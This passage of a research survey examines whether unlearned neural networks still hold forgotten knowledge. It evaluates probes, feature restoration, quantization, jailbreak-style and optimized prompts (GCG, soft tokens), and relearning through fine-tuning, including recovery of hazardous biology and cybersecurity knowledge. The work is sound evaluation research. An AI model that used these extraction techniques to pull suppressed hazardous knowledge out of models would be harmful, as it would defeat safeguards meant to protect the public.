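An engineer who only looked at these accuracies would report a complete success. Reversing one set of signs again would undo it.

### What a probe learns by itself

New probes can give false positives because they are trained on labelled examples of the forgotten class. A network that never saw a bird may still have features for wings, beaks and sky, and a probe could combine these into a good bird detector. High accuracy therefore counts as recovery only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy of the same probe on a network trained without the class.

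The same difficulty affects a test of language models that write code. These models memorize how to call functions from software libraries, and developers may want a model to forget a usage once the library has retired it. *Suppression is not Deletion* applied four unlearning methods to models with about 7 billion parameters. At every stage of unlearning, linear probes could distinguish retired usage from current usage about as well as in the original model. A little fine-tuning also restored the knowledge in the models' behaviour.

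Equal probe scores before and after unlearning show that unlearning didn't change whatever the probes use. But retired and current calls often contain different words, and a probe might score well just by recognising them. To rule this out, a tester could train the probe on some functions and test it on others. If the probe correctly marks a function as retired when that function wasn't in its training data, and can't do so with activations from a reference model, the information must come from the unlearned model.

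A probe can easily learn a task itself, even if the model doesn't hold the relevant knowledge. A linear probe on 4,096 activations has 4,096 weights, so it can fit any labels on up to 4,096 texts if the activations for those texts are linearly independent. A perfect score on those training texts is therefore not evidence that the model still has the knowledge. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control that gives each word an arbitrary label and measures how well a probe learns those labels. Only the amount by which the probe's score on the real task exceeds its score on this control can be good evidence about the model.

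A probe trained on sentences about Tammsoo, all labelled "Tartu", would learn to connect his name with the town even if the model had never been trained on text about him. A probe trained on other novelists' birthplaces and tested on his would be more informative. It could still rely on his surname being Estonian, so the tester would also need to run it on a reference model.

### Writing the features back in

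*Suppression or Deletion* puts the original features back into the unlearned network, which avoids training a new classifier. Jang, Lee and colleagues took an image model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of labelled pictures, and fine-tuned it on two smaller collections with ten classes each. They then made it unlearn birds from one and gas pumps from the other. With a sparse autoencoder, they picked out the 20 or 40 features most specific to the forgotten class. Switching these off in the original model lowered accuracy on that class by more than 80 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than one point, which showed that they had found features specific to that class.

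For each picture of the forgotten class, they ran the original and the unlearned network side by side and set each chosen feature to

$$\hat h = h_{\text{unl}}+\alpha\,(h_{\text{orig}}-h_{\text{unl}}),$$

where the two values on the right are the feature's values in the unlearned and the original network. They did this at one layer at a time. The table shows the accuracy on the forgotten class afterwards for 5 of the 12 methods. All five had reduced it to 0%.

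| Method | Birds, layers 8 / 9 / 10 | Gas pumps, layers 8 / 9 / 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the class | 95.7 / 99.6 / 99.4% | 43.4 / 84.8 / 99.0% |
| Training on random labels | 100 / 100 / 100% | 4.3 / 82.8 / 99.8% |
| SalUn | 63.3 / 72.8 / 96.3% | 33.2 / 97.1 / 100% |
| L1-Sparse | 97.6 / 99.1 / 99.4% | 84.7 / 91.2 / 96.9% |
| EU-K (resets layers) | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% |

The first row makes the rows below it harder to interpret. Its network was retrained from the pretrained checkpoint on only the nine classes to be kept, so its fine-tuning data contained no birds. It still "recovered" birds up to 99.6% of the time. Jang and colleagues conclude that features from pretraining persist and that even retraining only suppresses the class.

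Whether that is the right conclusion depends on what the network was supposed to forget. If someone had asked for their bird photographs to be removed from the fine-tuning data, the retrained network would fully meet the request and would be the reference model. The other methods' high scores would then be almost no evidence that they had retained anything from those photographs, because a network that never used them scores about as high. Random labels beat retraining by at most 4.3 points on birds. Other methods clearly exceed retraining mainly on gas pumps at layer 8, where L1-Sparse reached 84.7% and the retrained network 43.4%.

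If unlearning was supposed to remove the concept of a bird entirely, the proper reference model would have had no birds in its pretraining or later training. The retrained network is the wrong comparison because it had the same pretraining as the others, which included birds.

The test may also overstate recovery. With α = 1, the formula would restore a feature to its original value, but Jang and colleagues set α to 10. If a feature had the value 1 in the original network and 0.2 in the unlearned one, they would set it to 0.2 + 10 × 0.8, or 8.2. The later layers then receive a far stronger signal than they did in the original network. The retrained network's fine-tuning did not teach its output for "bird" to respond to birds, so the size of the boost may explain part of its score. Boosting an equal number of unrelated features by the same amount would be a good check.

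The zeros in the last row are also ambiguous. Jang and colleagues read EU-K's result as true deletion, but EU-K resets layers, and their test works only if later layers can use the restored features. If the reset has left those layers unable to use them, the score will be zero even if the earlier layers still represent birds.

### Rounding the weights

Compression can unintentionally restore forgotten answers. Quantization, a form of compression, stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model fits on cheaper hardware, and people who download open models do this routinely. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested its effect on models unlearned with methods that include a term to protect the retained material. At full precision, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. After quantization to 4 bits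 per weight, that average rose to 83%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute this to how little these methods change the weights. Suppose the weights in one group lie between −0.04 and 0.04. Four bits allow 16 levels, about 0.0053 apart, and quantization rounds each weight to the nearest level. If unlearning changed a weight by 0.0005, it has only about a 9% chance of rounding to a different level. The other 91% of weights round to the same levels as in the original model. With 8 bits there are 256 levels, about 0.0003 apart, so a change of 0.0005 nearly always survives. This fits the experiments, in which quantization to 8 bits restored little.

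This account is probably incomplete. In the example, 9% of the weights move by a whole step of 0.0053, so the average change across all weights is still about 0.0005. Rounding therefore preserves the edit on average, but replaces many tiny changes with a few large jumps, in places that depend on each weight's original value. An edit that pushed many weights consistently towards the same result should survive this fairly well. The failures suggest that unlearning often depended on a precise pattern of small changes, which rounding disrupted.

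Quantization has an advantage over most other tests for hidden knowledge because the rounding rule contains no information about the forgotten facts, so the answers can only come from the model. The finding is a problem for designers of unlearning methods because the small changes that leave the target knowledge recoverable also protect the rest of the model's knowledge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues proposed making larger changes, but only in the parts of the network most involved in the target material. Quantization has since become a routine stress test, and the 2025 benchmark toolkit OpenUnlearning uses it, together with relearning, to check whether measures of forgetting are robust.

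### Changing the question

People who can't see inside a model have to rely on prompts to recover unlearned knowledge, and some models resist these well. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on three model families. RMU and TAR resisted the attacks, but with ELM, one simple addition to the prompt brought accuracy back to 57.3%.

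TAR is also one of the methods for which Shone and Dunlap found the answer halfway through the layers. The two studies may have used different checkpoints, but both results can be true of the same model, because a model can withstand prompts and still contain the knowledge. Someone who can read the middle layers can easily recover an answer even if the last layers block it for every prompt.

The 2025 study also compared the models' written answers with the scores they gave internally to the answer choices. Because the two agreed closely, the study concluded that the format of the answers was unlikely to be hiding knowledge in unlearned models. This seems to conflict with the result that 14 models failed on letters but ranked the full answers correctly. The two findings can both be true if the internal scores were also for lettered choices, because a disturbance to how a model chooses letters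 would then lower both measures.

The most extensive recent prompt test gave less reassuring results. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on all of TOFU's fictitious authors, then used four methods to make it forget two of them. A second language model wrote prompts to draw out the answers to the 40 questions about those two authors, and revised the prompts that failed. It used eight kinds of prompt, including role-play, false claims of authority, hypothetical framing and text for the model to complete. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the right answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

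| Method | Forget Quality | Recovery, average | Lowest and highest by kind of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5%, 87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0%, 85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0%, 90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0%, 95.0% |

The model scored 87.5% before unlearning, so on this measure unlearning had achieved very little. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that knowledge can seem forgotten and still be recoverable. Multiple-choice prompts recovered the least for all four methods. That fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that a test with lettered answers can miss knowledge that other formats reveal.

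A high Forget Quality score is weaker evidence than it seems. The score is the p-value of the statistical test that Maini and colleagues devised for TOFU, so a value near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference between the unlearned model and one trained without the two authors. With 40 questions, the test can detect only large differences. The largest gap between the two models' results would have to reach 13 questions for the test to find a significant difference at the usual 5% level. A score of 0.919 corresponds to a largest gap of 5 questions and 0.765 to a gap of 6, so NPO and RMU differ in the table by only one question.

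The recovery figures are also hard to interpret because Gupta and colleagues didn't run the prompts on a model that had never seen the two authors. In their main example, SimNPO had a Forget Quality of 0.999, yet one of the prompts got the model to say that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model that knew nothing about him would probably guess the same from his name.

The judge also gave credit for wrong answers. When asked about the same author's parents' occupations, a model answered that his father was an architect and his mother a journalist. They were actually a florist and a game developer, but the judge scored the answer 0.739, far above the threshold. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. Of the other three, two were wrong answers counted as recoveries, and one was a right answer that scored 0.190, just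 below the threshold. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that ten chosen examples are too few to estimate an error rate.

They also report that the judge's scores correlate strongly (0.924) with ROUGE-L, a standard measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. But ROUGE-L would also have overrated the wrong answer about the parents. That answer uses 11 of the right answer's 14 words in the same order, so it scores above 0.7 even though both occupations are wrong. TOFU's answers are full sentences that repeat much of the question, so any model that answers in this style will seem to know something.

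How much this matters depends on what a never-trained model would score. If it scored, hypothetically, 60%, then 60% would indicate no recoverable knowledge and 87.5% would indicate all of it, so NPO's 72.8% would mean that a little under half was recoverable. If it scored zero, the same 72.8% would mean that five sixths was recoverable.

One result is evidence that guessing doesn't explain all the recoveries. If they came mainly from questions with easily guessed answers, the same questions should leak whatever the method. Gupta and colleagues compared the leakage scores question by question and found correlations between methods of only −0.02 to 0.29, though an unreliable judge would also produce low correlations. Some of the recovered answers are also hard to explain as guesses. One model answered that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize, and another repeated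 a whole sentence about Nikolai Abilov's parents nearly word for word. Some of the knowledge clearly survived, but the percentages in the table are upper estimates.

Translation recovered far less. Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 questions into seven other languages and counted a response as a leak if its ROUGE-L score exceeded 0.3. Only 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95%) met that threshold. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, by contrast, had reported substantial access through other languages. The scoring may partly explain the disagreement. If the reference answers stayed in English, a correct answer in Arabic or Hindi would share no words with them and would not count as a leak. The leak rate in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese was zero. In German, it was 10%, or four questions in 40, for each of the four methods. The agreement between methods suggests that these four questions may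 have been easy to guess or full of names that stay the same in German.

### Facts supplied in the conversation

A prompt can also contain material that helps the model recall knowledge. Worked examples are the mildest kind. Doshi and Stickland got their large gains partly by putting five worked examples before the question. Such examples can reveal hidden knowledge, but they can also just show the model how to answer.

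*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) went further by supplying true facts about the forgotten author in tests on the same 40 TOFU questions. In one version, the prompt began with two other questions about the author and their correct answers. A stronger version reintroduced forgotten knowledge over several turns of conversation. After that conversation, the model unlearned with SimNPO scored slightly higher than the model before unlearning, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.544 against 0.529, and 0.248 against 0.244 on a second measure of leakage. For another method, EASE, the second measure was only 0.005 with two facts in the prompt and 0.007 after the conversation.

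*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* describes SimNPO as fully undone by a single such exchange. The contrast with EASE shows at least that the conversation didn't just give every model the answers. But supplied facts can raise a score even if the model remembers nothing. They show the model how TOFU's answers are worded, which is enough to increase ROUGE-L, and they can also reveal other answers. For example, one TOFU question asks what an author's parents did, and another asks how their professions influenced the author's writing. A model that has just read the first answer can work out much of the second. A test that supplies facts in the prompt therefore needs held-out facts and a reference model, just as a relearning test does.

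### Prompts that contain the answer

The worst false positives come from prompts tuned by computer to produce a particular answer. *BLADE* (2026) used one such method, GCG, to test unlearned models on 25 TOFU questions. GCG adds 20 tokens to the end of a question and swaps them one by one, over 200 steps, to make the right answer more probable. If it succeeds, the model may have retained the answer, or the search may have found 20 tokens that would make any model give it. *BLADE* counted an answer as a success if its ROUGE-L score reached 0.5, a threshold that the wrong answer about the florist and the game developer would have passed.

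A more powerful version replaces words with numbers. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers before the first layer, and someone who holds the weights can choose those numbers directly, creating what researchers call a soft token. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Szyller and colleagues found that soft tokens, which had seemed a good way to extract unlearned information, could bring out any information if the tester knew the target text. This was true whichever unlearning method had been used and whether or not the text had ever been in the model's training data. Between one and ten soft tokens were enough to make a model print random strings of more than 400 characters.

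No model could have memorized those strings, so the information must have been in the soft tokens. A random string of 400 keyboard characters contains about 2,600 bits. One soft token with 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold about 65,500 bits, enough for about 25 such strings. A suffix of 20 ordinary tokens holds much less, about 340 bits if the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, but that is still far more than "Tartu" needs.

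A tester can still use tuned prompts if they are tuned on different facts from the ones being tested. The tester could search for one suffix that recovers the birthplaces of ten forgotten novelists, then add it to the question about Tammsoo. The suffix can't contain "Tartu" unless one of the ten was born there, so a correct answer that the reference model doesn't also give would have to come from the unlearned model. That would be good evidence that the model still holds the fact, although both ordinary and tuned prompts seem to recover less than training does. On TOFU, *UnlearningSoup* (2026) found relearning substantially more aggressive than prompt-based attacks.

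## How much does further training bring back, and how is that told apart from new learning?

An unlearned model fine-tuned on the sentence "Kaarel Tammsoo was born in Tartu" will soon answer "Tartu" when asked where he was born. So would a model whose earlier training data never mentioned Tammsoo, which means we can't distinguish recovery from new learning by the regained score alone.

Researchers now use three controls to tell recovery from new learning. They test only on facts left out of the new training data, run the same training on a network with random weights, or run it on a reference model that never learned the target material. Testing on left-out facts is the most useful control for large language models, because a reference model for pretraining facts rarely exists.

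### Testing on facts the training left out

Deeb and Roger start with a list of facts where knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others. They split the list into five groups of 157 facts and make a model unlearn all five. Then they retrain the model on four groups (628 facts) and test it on the fifth. They do this twice, with a different test group each time, and average the scores.

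The unlearning step uses plain sentences, such as "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975", while the retraining and the test use four-option questions. The original model goes through the same retraining, and its score is the yardstick:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}} .$$

Practice with the question format can raise both scores, so it doesn't count as recovery.

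Most of the effort goes into making the facts independent. The hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP, for example, contains several questions about the same program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, so training on one reveals the answer to another. Filtering left only 785 of 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. Deeb and Roger also used the years of twentieth-century events and questions from the exam-style test MMLU. For MMLU, they retrained on four broad subject areas and tested on a fifth.

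The three unlearning methods tested on Llama 3 8B were RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and training on wrong answers. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three collections, as long as unlearning had lowered the retain score by no more than 5%. Even when a stronger RMU setting reduced the retain score to 25%, the level of guessing, retraining brought back most of the held-out years.

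The 88% figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because it ignores guessing. Suppose the original model scores 80%. The unlearned model then scores at least 70.4% after further training. Guessing alone would give 25%, so the model has recovered 45.4 of the 55 points that reflect knowledge, or about 83%. The recovery rate also includes facts the model never lost. Training on wrong answers lowered scores the least, so part of its high recovery rate reflects knowledge it never removed.

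There is no model that never learned these facts to compare against, so some right answers may come from reasoning. An MMLU question about the resistance in a wattmeter offers "low", "very low", "high" and "almost zero". Someone who knows nothing about wattmeters might still pick "high", because the other three options mean nearly the same thing. A question about Juan Carlos offers 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, which are much harder to choose between without knowing the answer. The result on the questions about years is therefore the most convincing of the three.

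### Why facts added by fine-tuning flatter the methods

Deeb and Roger could run the missing control on a fourth collection, the random names and birth years, because they had taught the model those facts by fine-tuning. A model never taught them scored 31.2% at best. They tried six learning rates (the size of each training step), checked the model after each of six passes through the data, and kept the best of the 36 results. Random guessing would do about as well, since the best of 36 attempts at the 314 questions would average about 30%.

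RMU still had a high recovery rate on these birthdays, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100%, that is barely above the never-trained model's score. So these two methods, which had hidden nearly all the pretraining facts, seem to have removed nearly all the fine-tuned ones.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. This is plausible, because a short fine-tuning run makes one small change to the weights, and gradient ascent on the same sentences may roughly reverse it. A well-known fact, by contrast, appears many times in pretraining, in many wordings, and the model may store it in many places. The experiment used only one fine-tuned collection, so it can't show whether this explanation is correct. Even so, a method that passes a relearning test on TOFU, whose facts are also fine-tuned,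 could easily fail on pretraining facts.

The first version of the birthday dataset gave the opposite result. It listed a few names twice with different birth years, and retraining did recover the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for those two methods.

Low recovery on held-out facts doesn't guarantee removal either, because the test can miss facts that a method has hidden one by one. Suppose the model's readiness to give the answer to question i is

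$$f_i-s-s_i ,$$

where fᵢ is the strength of the stored fact, s is suppression that all the forgotten facts share, and sᵢ is suppression that applies only to this fact. Retraining on other facts can reduce s, but it has no reason to change the sᵢ of a held-out fact.

To see how serious this is, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew contained hidden knowledge. They taught it random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. Then they changed only the second half to make it unlearn some of the birthdays and keep the others. Because the unlearning left the first half unchanged, the facts had to still be there. The model scored 35% on the forgotten birthdays and 82% on the ones it was meant to keep, so the hiding was fairly selective. Retraining raised the score on the forgotten birthdays to 83%, so even here much of the suppression must have been common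 to the forgotten facts.

### Starting from random weights

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares relearning with learning from scratch. It studies narrow fine-tuning, not an unlearning method, but the effect is similar because the model stops producing something it used to produce.

They trained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, each symbol can expand into any of six pairs of lower-level symbols, which are like synonyms, and after four rounds of expansion a single symbol becomes a string of 16 tokens. They then fine-tuned the network on strings that used only three of the six pairs, treating the rules for the other three as deleted. The share of deleted rules in the network's output soon fell from one half to nearly zero. But when the network read strings that contained deleted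 rules, it could still use those rules to predict what came next, and it kept this ability for orders of magnitude more training steps than it took to stop producing them.

Luo and colleagues then retrained the network on the full grammar from different points in the fine-tuning. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the rules in its output. As long as the internal representations were intact, the network relearned the deleted rules of the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. After very long fine-tuning, it kept this advantage only at the top level and took longer than a new network to learn the lower levels.

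The lowest level was an exception because its deleted rules always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, even while a linear probe could still read the relevant symbols almost perfectly. A new network picks up these simple rules almost at once, whereas the fine-tuned network first has to undo the suppression. A tester who only counted steps would have wrongly concluded that nothing was left of the rules. Relearning times also rose at every level before the representations began to decay, so they partly measure how strongly the fine-tuning had suppressed the rules. These results come from a single run.

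The long delay comes from how the training algorithm, Adam, updates weights. It changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. After t steps, a weight has moved about ηt if the changes all point the same way, but only about η√t if their directions are random, because random changes mostly cancel. Moving a weight by 1,000 step lengths therefore takes 1,000 steps in the first case and a million in the second. Luo and colleagues tested this explanation with three learning rates. The time until the deleted rules vanished from the output was proportional to 1/η, as expected for a steady push, and the time until the representations decayed was proportional to 1/η², as expected for random drift. Short fine-tuning would therefore tend to remove a rule from the output while leaving its representations largely intact.

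A network with random weights is a poor baseline, though, because it lacks everything else the fine-tuned network knows. Luo and colleagues made a better comparison in an experiment with real text. They trained a small language model on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. After 100 steps of fine-tuning, the model had practically stopped writing French, but retraining on mixed text brought French back almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, relearning French took nearly as long as it did for a model trained only on English. That English-only model learned French from less data than a network with random weights needed. Comparing the fine-tuned model only with random weights would therefore have mistaken part of the advantage of knowing English for a memory of French.

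### Giving the reference model the same training

The English-only model is a reference model, and running the same training on it is the most direct control when building one is practical. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) turned this comparison into a measure, using knowledge-graph embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. These models represent each person, place and relation as a list of numbers. In one common type, the list for "Tammsoo" plus the list for "born in" should be close to the list for "Tartu". People continue to train these models as new facts arrive.

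Facts in a graph help to predict one another. If the new data include Tammsoo's school in Tartu, even a model that never learned his birthplace may come to rank Tartu highly. Fazel and colleagues therefore subtract whatever the reference model gains. Let M be the unlearned model and R the reference model, let M′ and R′ be the same models after the update, and let F be a score for how highly a model ranks the forgotten facts. (F is the average of 1/rank, so a fact in first place counts 1 and one in tenth place counts 0.1.) Then

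$$\text{leakage}=\big[F(M')-F(M)\big]-\big[F(R')-F(R)\big].$$

Fazel and colleagues removed a tenth of the facts from a graph called FB15k-237, then trained on true facts that included none of the removed ones. With the unlearning method GraphDPO, the leakage came to 76% of the knowledge that retraining without the removed facts would have erased, and with ZeroFisher it came to 129%. On a larger graph, the figures were 31% and 65% respectively. These are close to worst cases, because the researchers chose the most harmful of 48 update settings for each method and measured the leakage at its peak.

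Measuring gains instead of final scores can overstate leakage when a method has pushed the unlearned model's score too low. Suppose the reference model rises from 0.20 to 0.22 and the unlearned model rises from 0.10 to 0.22. The leakage is 0.10, even though both models end at the same score and nobody could recover more from one than from the other. This may help explain how a figure can exceed 100%. The problem matters little for GraphDPO on FB15k-237, where the unlearned model started close to the reference model's level and ended far above it.

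Fazel and colleagues traced the leakage to lists of numbers that forgotten and new facts share. To make the model forget Tammsoo's birthplace, a method changes the lists for Tammsoo and Tartu, which also damages other true facts about Tartu. Later training repairs those facts by changing Tartu's list back, and this also restores the birthplace. Kodama and colleagues found a similar effect in small networks, where an erased clause came back after they retrained the networks on other clauses.

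### Sentence form or topic?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can restore knowledge that a language model has unlearned. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an early case from Shengyuan Hu and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel. After training on general descriptions of the characters, the model reproduced the passage. Łucki and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the hazardous capabilities of a model unlearned with RMU by fine-tuning it on ten unrelated examples.

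Yoon and colleagues found that a text's topic matters less to how much knowledge it restores than earlier results suggested. In BLUR, a later benchmark from Hu's group, texts closer to the forgotten topic brought back more, which seemed to confirm the usual explanation that related topics help the model recall what it had learned. But BLUR's texts also differ in length, so one pass through a longer text involves more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps and counted the best score along the way, most of the difference disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, even training on *Lorem ipsum*, the printers' Latin filler, worked about as well as training on passages about Harry.

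Some of this may not be recovered knowledge. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the original model's answer. Gradient ascent can leave a model producing gibberish, and training that gets it to write ordinary sentences again would raise the score regardless of what it knew.

Yoon and colleagues proposed that shared sentence form matters more than topic in relearning, and tested this on TOFU with a stricter score that counted only exact names. A model had to forget ten authors. The test questions described an author, typically by place and date of birth, and asked for the full name. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors. A second contained questions in the same form as the test questions, but about authors the model was meant to keep.

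In one series of runs, training on questions about the same authors brought back no names in 47 steps. Training on questions in the same form brought back 20% of the names after 11 steps, 80% after 23 and 70% after 47. A reference model trained without the ten authors gave none of the names after either kind of training, so the recovered names must have come from the unlearned model.

Surprisingly, the same-author questions failed even though they contain the authors' names. One asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born and gives Kuwait City as the answer. But the same-form questions had an advantage too, since they gave the model practice at the tested task, naming an author from a description. The experiment shows that sharing a task with the test matters more than sharing a subject, but it can't isolate the effect of grammar.

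Gradient ascent had made the stock opening of the answers ("The full name of the author is …") much less probable, but had affected the names less. In a follow-up test, Yoon and colleagues wrote the opening into the prompt, and the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Unlearning had therefore suppressed the opening but left the name in the model. When they reworded the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, the model given the opening produced the right name 30% of the time after 25 unlearning steps and never after longer unlearning.

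Sentence form is a weaker explanation outside TOFU. Yoon and colleagues score the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1, based on how many single-character changes would turn one into the other. The same-form questions score 0.45 against the TOFU test questions, and the same-author questions score 0.23. Against the Harry Potter material, though, passages about Harry score 0.19 and *Lorem ipsum* scores 0.18. Latin filler doesn't share the form of an English question, so almost any two texts would probably score about 0.18, and shared form can't explain why the filler worked.

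In another experiment, they took sentences from a biochemistry article, replaced the key terms with nonsense and fine-tuned an unlearned model on the result. One altered sentence contained the phrases "basilican motif" and "baroque ion". After about 24 steps, the model answered questions about the original article nearly as well as before unlearning. However, the altered text kept the name of the enzyme and words such as "catalytic" and "cleaves", so it shared the article's topic as well as its form. The test also had only five questions.

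### Why unrelated training undoes suppression

Topic and form may both work through the same mechanism. A small training step on new text changes the loss on a forgotten answer by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{target}}\approx-\eta\;\nabla L_{\text{target}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}} ,$$

where each ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on that text rises fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the new text also makes the forgotten answer more probable. In the unlearned models, Yoon and colleagues found that the gradients of the same-form questions lay much closer to those of the test questions than the gradients of the same-author questions did.

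Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived a more detailed account. They asked how fine-tuning changes the probability that a model behaves in some chosen way. Applied to unlearning, that could be the probability a of an answer that doesn't reveal the forgotten fact. In the simplest case, with one-word answers and no interaction between different words, their result becomes

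$$\Delta a=\eta\,a(1-a)\,\big[D-a\,C_{\text{hide}}+(1-a)\,C_{\text{reveal}}\big].$$

D, the driving force, is positive if the new data favour the model's non-revealing answers and negative if they favour its revealing ones. The other two terms are the rebound force. C_hide measures how concentrated the non-revealing answers are. It is 1 if the model always gives the same one, and 1/10 if it chooses equally among ten. C_reveal measures this for the revealing answers.

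Suppose a is 0.95, "Tartu" is the only revealing answer, and the new data favour neither side. If the model always evades in the same words, the bracket is −0.95 + 0.05 = −0.90, so training pushes it back towards "Tartu". If it uses ten evasions equally often, the bracket is −0.095 + 0.05 = −0.045, and the push is 20 times weaker. Training on data unrelated to Tammsoo could therefore bring back his birthplace, most easily in a model that always evades in the same words.

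Experiments on safety training support this. Huang and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests, using anything from a single fixed sentence to ten different styles of refusal. When they then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions, those with less varied refusals became unsafe faster. Yoon and colleagues similarly found that unlearned models trained to refuse instead of giving the forgotten names recovered nearly all the names within a few steps, faster than models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO.

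Huang and colleagues also predicted that reversed training leaves a trace. They trained models towards a behaviour, trained them back until they behaved like the original, and then repeated the first training. The behaviour returned faster when the first round had been longer. The reversed models also gave the first round's text a higher probability than the original model did. For the safety data, the average log-probability per token in one small model was −1.376 originally, −1.152 after reversing a first round of 128 steps, and −1.041 after reversing one of 1,024. The gap between the original and the 128-step model may be misleading, because the reverse training used the same prompts and the original model had not received it either. The rise from 128 steps to 1,024 is better evidence of a trace.

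None of these models had undergone unlearning. Huang and colleagues offer their theory only as a possible explanation of benign relearning, and they exclude both RMU and knowledge learned in pretraining. The theory therefore does not cover the main result of the held-out test, which is that facts from pretraining return.

### One fact or a whole domain

The table sets out how much training some of these recoveries took.

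| What came back | Further training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of ten authors' names | 23 steps of 16 questions about other authors | Reference model: 0% |
| Answers to five questions on one article | About 24 steps on altered sentences | None |
| At least 88% of the original score on 157 pretraining facts | Up to six passes through 628 other facts | Original model after the same training |
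| French, after 100 steps of English | Very few steps on mixed text | English-only model: far slower |

The number of training steps needed to bring knowledge back depends on how the model is trained. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added weights, brought the names back faster than training the whole model. They used a learning rate 50 times higher for LoRA, which may account for part of the difference.

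Showing that a model has recovered a single fact takes a stricter test than showing that it has recovered a domain. If the test is one question with four options, and the tester checks 36 versions of the model that all guess independently, at least one will almost certainly be right. With 157 questions, picking the best of the 36 raises the score only a few points above chance. A single fact can still be good evidence if the answer could not be guessed. The name "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" meets that condition, but a model could guess "Tartu" from a novelist's Estonian surname.

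A high score on a domain, however, doesn't show what happened to any particular fact in it. A model that answers 70% of the held-out questions correctly still misses 30%, and Tammsoo's birthplace could be among them. People worried about hazardous knowledge will care mostly about the domain, but an average is of little use to someone who asked for their own record to be deleted.

### Does quick relearning mean that the features were intact?

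Relearning speed alone is weak evidence of whether a model still had the knowledge. The English-only model learned French quickly although it had never known any, so fast learning can come from a good starting point rather than memory. The lowest-level grammar rules came back slowly even though their representations were intact, so slow relearning does not necessarily mean the knowledge was removed.

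But a good starting point can't explain how the model recovered the held-out facts. It helps a model learn from its training data, and those data don't include the year Juan Carlos became king. General knowledge might narrow the answer to the 1970s, but it couldn't pick out the right one of four years within a seven-year span. A good starting point also can't explain the authors' names, which the reference model never produced. In these cases the information must have been in the unlearned weights.

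If training on some unlearned facts also brings back held-out ones, that supports the premise that unlearning leaves stored knowledge in place. It isn't evidence for or against superposition or sparsity, so it doesn't show that the model stored the facts in the way the theory of sparse recovery describes. Suppressed facts can survive with or without superposition, as the toy layer of linked questions and answers showed. Even a plain lookup table with one slot for each fact would return its held-out entries once training on the others had removed a shared block on its output.

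The theorems also concern a decoder that reads fixed activations, whereas relearning changes the weights that produce them. To compare the two, a tester could keep the weights fixed, train a sparse decoder on the model's activations for four groups of facts, and test it on the fifth. If the decoder did as well as retraining, the missing facts would be present in the activations, but if only retraining worked, they would be in the weights without reaching the activations. Existing results on RMU suggest the second, at least for simple decoders. Deeb and Roger note that linear probes fail on RMU models, although jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge and retraining recovers most of it.

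## Do deeper removal or never learning the material resist recovery better?

A recovery test can distinguish good methods from bad ones only if some models pass it. Most of the unlearned language models in the earlier experiments recovered much of the knowledge they had supposedly lost. Models that never learned the material are the most likely to pass.

### Leaving the text out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, leaving text on dangerous biology out of some of the training runs. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

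O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. They say a few hundred steps are enough to undo the safeguards that developers add after training. The filtered models withstood all but one of the attacks better than any unfiltered model did.

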